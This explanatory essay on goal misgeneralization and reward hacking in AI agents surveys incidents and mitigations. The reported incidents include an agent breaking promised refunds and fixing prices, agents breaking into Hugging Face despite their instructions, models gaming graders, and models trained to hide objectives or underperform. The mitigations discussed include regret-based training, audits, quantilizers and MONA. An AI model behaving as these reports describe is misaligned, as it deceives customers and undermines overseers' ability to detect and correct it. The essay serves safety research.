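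The Decoder describes one agent that declared its business dead and refused to do anything more because it regarded the situation as a matter for the police. Another, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrongly concluded that a supplier had cheated it and sent increasingly wild legal threats. Agents usually began to fail when they misread their situation, for example by misinterpreting a delivery schedule, and they seldom recovered.

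These are capability failures. Threatening a supplier or abandoning the business doesn't serve the intended goal or any obvious proxy for it. The threats may have escalated because a language model continues the text in front of it, so each threat made another more likely, just as each error took the copied driver further from the road.

Later models have done much better at the same kind of work. In a newer version of the simulation, models were prompted to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance after a year. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 made more money than any earlier model. It also promised a customer a refund that it never paid, and agreed prices with competing machines.

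The comparison is rough because the simulation changed along with the models, but it does show a shift from erratic failure to reliable pursuit of a flawed goal. When an early agent broke down, it lost its own money, and anyone who checked the balance could see the failure. The later agent's balance looked excellent, while its customers and the people who paid the fixed prices bore the cost. However, the later agent was following a prompt whose writers had given it a goal that left out honesty and fair dealing. The result is evidence of what a capable agent may do with an incomplete goal, but it tells us much less about whether training gives agents such goals without anyone asking for them.

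Agents in real shops have become steadier too. Andon Labs also has an AI running a vending machine at Anthropic's office, and co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". This is the company's assessment of its own product, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if long tasks always made agents fail. It also shows that an agent can pursue a commercial goal for months without any reported disaster.

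### One goal or many

In the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI models are psychologically complex and not fixed on one narrow goal. Researchers at Anthropic have developed a related idea, the persona selection model, in which a language model resembles an actor that can play a vast range of characters, including the assistant that people talk to. They point out that assistants often seem to express emotions, such as frustration with a difficult task, although nobody trained them to.

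The Hugging Face agents partly support this view. They were thrilled to find one another, talked about fairness and kept promises to their peers, and at least one refused to deceive a stranger by email even while taking part in a large-scale break-in. No short statement of a goal would have predicted all of this behavior. But an observer who knew only that the agents were trying to pass would have predicted what nearly all of them were looking for.

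Both descriptions can be right, because a system with many motives may still act on the same one whenever similar circumstances arise. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. A model might try to please the user in conversation and the grader in a coding task that resembles its training. That would make it less dangerous than a system that pursues one goal in every situation, but developers give agents the most freedom to act in coding tasks.

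Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like trying to get good results in training and evaluation. This agrees with the trend in o3, though that trend comes from a single run.

Paul Christiano pioneered training AI from human feedback and has long warned of a substantial risk of an AI takeover. In November 2026, he warned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His warning is general and doesn't describe a specific case of a wrong goal, habit or instruction, but the o3 experiments and the Hugging Face incident give good reason to take it seriously.

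A tendency to game graders is not enough to make an agent try to take over. The Hugging Face agents often tried to get past automated checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. An agent that wants to pass the current test has little reason to care what happens afterward, whereas one that wants high scores for as long as possible has a reason to stop people from changing how they grade. A third kind of agent might try to please the grader only to protect some other goal. All three would side with the grader in the experiments on o3, and Højmark and colleagues did not try to tell them apart.

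## Using a goal's predictability to find and limit its error

When the fixed-goal tic-tac-toe planner moves first on the 4×4 board, it always loses. Its designer can spot the mistake in one game, reproduce it in the next, and remove it by rewriting the line that states the goal. The lookup table's errors vary by position, so the designer has to correct its entries one at a time. Averaging several attempts reduces erratic errors but not a consistent one, which somebody has to find.

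A trained network has no line of code that states its goal, so correcting the goal usually means more training. A single change to the training can still affect behaviour in many situations. For example, placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the agent's failure to pursue it. Misplaced habits take more work to correct. Murray and colleagues traced many of Tülu 3's failures to accidental patterns in its training data, and a developer would probably have to fix each pattern separately.

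### Situations that separate the goals

The most direct method is to put the system in a situation where the intended goal and a suspected proxy call for different actions. In Monster Gridworld, the agent trained on games of 25 steps kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters. Shah and colleagues trained another agent on games of 100 steps, long enough for it to experience a world without monsters. That agent behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. The short games had contained some evidence about the right goal, since apples earned rewards and shields never did, but pursuing shields had reduced the agent's reward too little to correct its behavior.

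A person had to notice that the length of the game mattered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to search automatically for situations that expose a goal's error. An agent's *regret* in a level is the best achievable return minus the return it gets. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels, while *minimax regret* training uses an adversary to pick the levels where the agent's regret is highest. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, so the adversary picks levels with the cheese elsewhere.

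With perfect training, this rules out goal misgeneralization on any mix of the available levels:

1. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy does as well as possible in every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. If training gets within ε of that, the agent's regret is at most ε in every level.
3. Its average regret is then at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after training.

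A proxy policy that has the maximum loss of 1 in 1% of levels and no loss in the rest has an average loss of only 0.01, which may be too small for ordinary training to correct. An adversary that chooses only those levels raises the average loss to 1.

Real adversaries are less thorough. In a game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to separate the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The best adversary could edit levels and had the exact best possible score for each one. It performed well in all three games tested, even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals. Without the exact scores, the adversary had to estimate the best possible score from the best the agent had achieved so far. This worked badly in the game with keys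 and chests, where an agent rarely gets a high score by chance when chests are scarce, and the level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary training.

Designers can use this method without knowing the proxy, but they need levels that expose it, or edits that can create such levels, and a reward that is correct in them. Such a reward may be hard to provide for language models, whose graders could well be least reliable in the unusual cases an adversary would look for. The evidence so far comes from small mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable systems to make better adversaries, which would be a useful exception to the rule that capability makes a wrong goal more dangerous.

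Some situations are too dangerous to use as tests. Carlsmith points out that nobody can safely check whether an AI would reject a real chance to take control, because there may be no second attempt if the AI takes it. Safe tests also become scarcer as systems improve, since an AI that is very good at hacking is dangerous on most networks. People do sometimes trust behaviour they have never tested, as when someone is confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them given the chance. Researchers can also run an AI on an enormous number of harmless inputs and vary the details until they find what triggers a bad response, an advantage they have over psychologists. A reproducible error is much easier to study this way than an erratic one.

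All this evidence is misleading if the system behaves well because it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues put their information about graders into invented documents partly to avoid this. Carlsmith considers it essential to prevent an AI from faking good behaviour. Developers who manage that still have to predict how the AI will act in dangerous situations, but it won't be trying to hide this from them.

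### Keeping several goals in play

If several goals fit a system's training, the system could keep track of them instead of settling on one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and the robot drives into it.

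Their method treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the places she had in mind. Let w be a candidate for the true reward, expressed as weights on features such as grass and lava, and let φ̃ be the average amount of each feature the robot encounters in training when it follows Alice's reward. Then

P(w | Alice's reward) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

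where P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand, β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards, and Z(w) compares her reward with others she could have written. Training contained no lava, so the amount of lava is zero whatever reward she wrote, and the weight on lava drops out of the calculation. The robot ends up exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, even though Alice's reward gave lava no penalty.

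It can then plan cautiously. Suppose reaching the target earns 20 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes 10 steps and crosses three squares of lava, while the detour takes 16 steps.

| Value of each lava square | Direct route | Way round | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| −2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| −10 | −20 | 4 | 0 |

A robot that judges each route by its worst plausible result goes around the lava. This detour loses 6 points if lava turns out to be harmless. If three squares of lava lie across every route, the robot stays where it is. It would avoid doormats in the same way if Alice had left them out of her reward, so a robot in a varied world might do very little.

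In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot avoided lava even when its designer had provided no lava detector. The robot still needed a set of candidate rewards that included one close to the correct reward.

Asking a person can reduce how much an agent loses by being cautious. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore 50 levels with the coin in new places, without telling it the reward. Their algorithm compared what the agent saw with its training and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could then choose between two pictures, one for each goal.

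| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, choosing at random whether to jump or drop | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal that a person chose | 71.7% |

One answer from a person improved the result by about six percentage points over hedging between the goals. The agents with two candidate goals also had the advantage of practising in the new levels. The result comes from a single game and is hard for others to check because the algorithm belongs to the company Aligned AI.

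An agent that can ask for help must also ask at the right time. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever it was unsure which action to take. This helped, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual image worked only about as well as asking at random.

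The agent's internal representation apparently did not include the coin, so the agent didn't detect a misplaced coin as unusual. The researchers also trained a separate system on the new levels to decide when to call the expert. It called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when the coin was absent, and it far outperformed the other methods. A system could therefore learn when to call for help, but only if it had already seen the situations it was supposed to find surprising. An agent that is confidently wrong about its goal may have no uncertainty that would prompt it to call for help.

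Theory supports asking for help as a way to avoid mistakes that can't be undone. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), an agent acts by itself in states close to ones it has already asked about and consults a mentor elsewhere, with the aim of avoiding catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. The agent can learn safely in situations that are only slightly unfamiliar. If every situation is very unfamiliar, it cannot safely find out which actions are beneficial, so caution prevents it from learning at all.

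### Audits for hidden behaviour

An auditor looks for a goal that the developer hasn't guessed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its reward and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another auditing game, talking to the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

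Teams of people can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger test with an AI auditor. They implanted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and hard-coding answers to a program's tests. They combined two ways of teaching each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses in each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

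| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the openings of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| The auditor adjusts the target's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The auditor reliably found behaviours that showed up in ordinary conversation, such as flattery, by chatting with the model. It had more trouble with behaviours that needed a particular trigger. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, and chatting rarely exposed this. But when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of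 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The behaviour's consistency helped only once the auditor had a clue about which situation to test.

Tools that examine a model's internal state sometimes revealed the right clue without leading to the answer. For the model that hard-coded test answers, one tool highlighted the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a correct hypothesis but hard to think of one.

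Success also depended heavily on how the target model was trained. The best tool found 86.6% of the behaviours in models that had learned them from documents describing the behaviours and had milder training against confessing. For models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Goals that emerge by accident may be even harder to find, because the narrow training used to implant these behaviours can leave clear traces in a network. Some of the implanted behaviours, such as becoming more and more peppy, are closer to habits than goals, so the benchmark can't show whether a goal is easier to find.

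### Limits on optimization

Developers can also limit the damage from an error they haven't found. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It starts with a distribution D of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by the proxy goal. It then keeps the best fraction q and picks one at random, with the same relative probabilities as in D.

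Discarding the rest makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. If c(a) is the harm from action a that the proxy leaves out, and harm can't be negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary actions.

For example, if ordinary actions do 0.001 units of harm on average and q is 0.01, the quantilizer does at most 0.1 units on average. It reaches that limit only if all the harm comes from the 1% of actions that the proxy ranks highest.

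When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates ordinary behaviour, as a habit-based policy might. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among ordinary actions. It uses its goal to choose among them, and the restriction to ordinary actions keeps it from pursuing that goal in strange ways.

When 100 units are split between x and y, a quantilizer's loss depends heavily on which actions count as ordinary. Suppose people normally give x between 40 and 60 units, with every amount equally likely. They lose about 0.013 on average compared with an even split. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and a proxy that counts only x gives x between 58 and 60 units and loses about 0.033. That is worse than imitating people but far better than the maximizer, whose loss had no limit. If x can ordinarily be anything from 0 to 100, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives x at least 99 units and loses about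 4.2 on average.

The guarantee also weakens in repeated games, as MIRI notes. If a disaster takes six steps and the quantilizer chooses each step separately with q = 0.1, it can make each step ten times as likely and the whole sequence a million times as likely. Choosing a complete plan at once avoids this multiplication, but developers then need a distribution of complete ordinary plans.

Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilizing offers the best guarantee when the proxy can greatly overstate an action's value but can't understate it by much. If the proxy might understate value without limit but can overstate it only by a limited amount, either imitating or maximizing gives a better guarantee. If both errors could be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. The essay *when to use quantilization* suggests that tasks with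 far-reaching effects may fall into this last case, and leaves open whether quantilizers could handle any important task.

Carey also trained quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations on three simulated tasks. All the quantilizers did better on the true measure than agents that maximized the proxy. In one task, the maximizer leaned forward to score well on the proxy and fell over. However, the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only on that task, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse on the other two.

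Choosing less greedily also brought modest benefits in more recent experiments with simulated robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot-control model proposed up to 75 movements at a time, and a physics simulator scored them for progress and safety. With an accurate simulator, going from one proposal to 75 raised the share of tasks that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8%. With deliberately inaccurate simulators, the share rose only to 47.0%, and on some tasks it fell.

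A filter that rejected every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe still let some unsafe movements through. In one set of decisions, their number rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75 proposals, because a wider search found more movements that only looked safe. Picking at random among the proposals, while favouring high scores, raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% when the simulator exaggerated the robot's responses. This helped less when the simulator had objects in the wrong positions, and no single setting was best in every case.

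Developers of language models already use a related limit, which *MONA* (2025) describes. They penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting point, which often comes from something like imitation. The penalty restricts the average change in behaviour, whereas a quantilizer restricts how much more likely any one action becomes. *MONA* proposes a different limit, on how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. For example, an agent that writes tests and then code could learn to write easy tests so that its code passes. It can't learn this if the reward for writing the tests depends on an overseer's approval and not on whether the code later passes.

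There are good reasons to doubt that such limits will be enough. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that weaker optimization doesn't fix an unreliable reward. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilizers will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and not just the dangerous part. It also warns that a simple version of the limit on how far ahead an agent looks might leave it unable to plan for the long term.

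### Values, rules and habits

Developers can also choose what kind of motive to instil. Broad values, such as concern for people's wellbeing, are compact goals that apply most widely, including to cases nobody listed, so any mistake in them applies just as widely. Carlsmith sees some reason to hope that training can get them roughly right. Language models learn early on, from human writing, what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Evolution couldn't shape human desires around the concept of genetic fitness in this way, because people didn't have that concept until recently. However, a model can understand honesty without caring about it.

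Rules about actions, such as "don't deceive the user", have less of that reach but tolerate more error. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which may be reliable enough for everyday use even though they can be fooled by doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person. Sabotage and escape would also plainly violate most reasonable instructions, so people can write rules against them and search for loopholes in advance. However, if an AI's concept of deception is strange, people will find it harder to predict how the AI will apply the rule in a new case.

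A habit, such as refusing requests that resemble known harmful ones, applies least beyond familiar situations. It won't lead a system to invent new ways of doing damage, and a developer can easily check it in familiar conditions. But it gives no protection against harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind, and it can make the system refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

Developers can combine these motives so that safety depends less on getting any one of them exactly right. In Carlsmith's account, whether an AI tries to seize power depends on how much it wants the power, how content it is with its permitted options, how averse it is to the means and how much it fears failing. A slightly wrong value may make an AI want more power than it should, but a strong aversion to deception or satisfaction with ordinary work could still keep it from acting on that desire. Carlsmith,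 who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay but was speaking for himself, also argues that people who count an AI's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence should count its good behaviour too.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so despite a restriction in their instructions, so a rule that exists only in a system's instructions may not be enough. A rule instilled by training as firmly as the goal of passing might have held up better, but the incident didn't test that.
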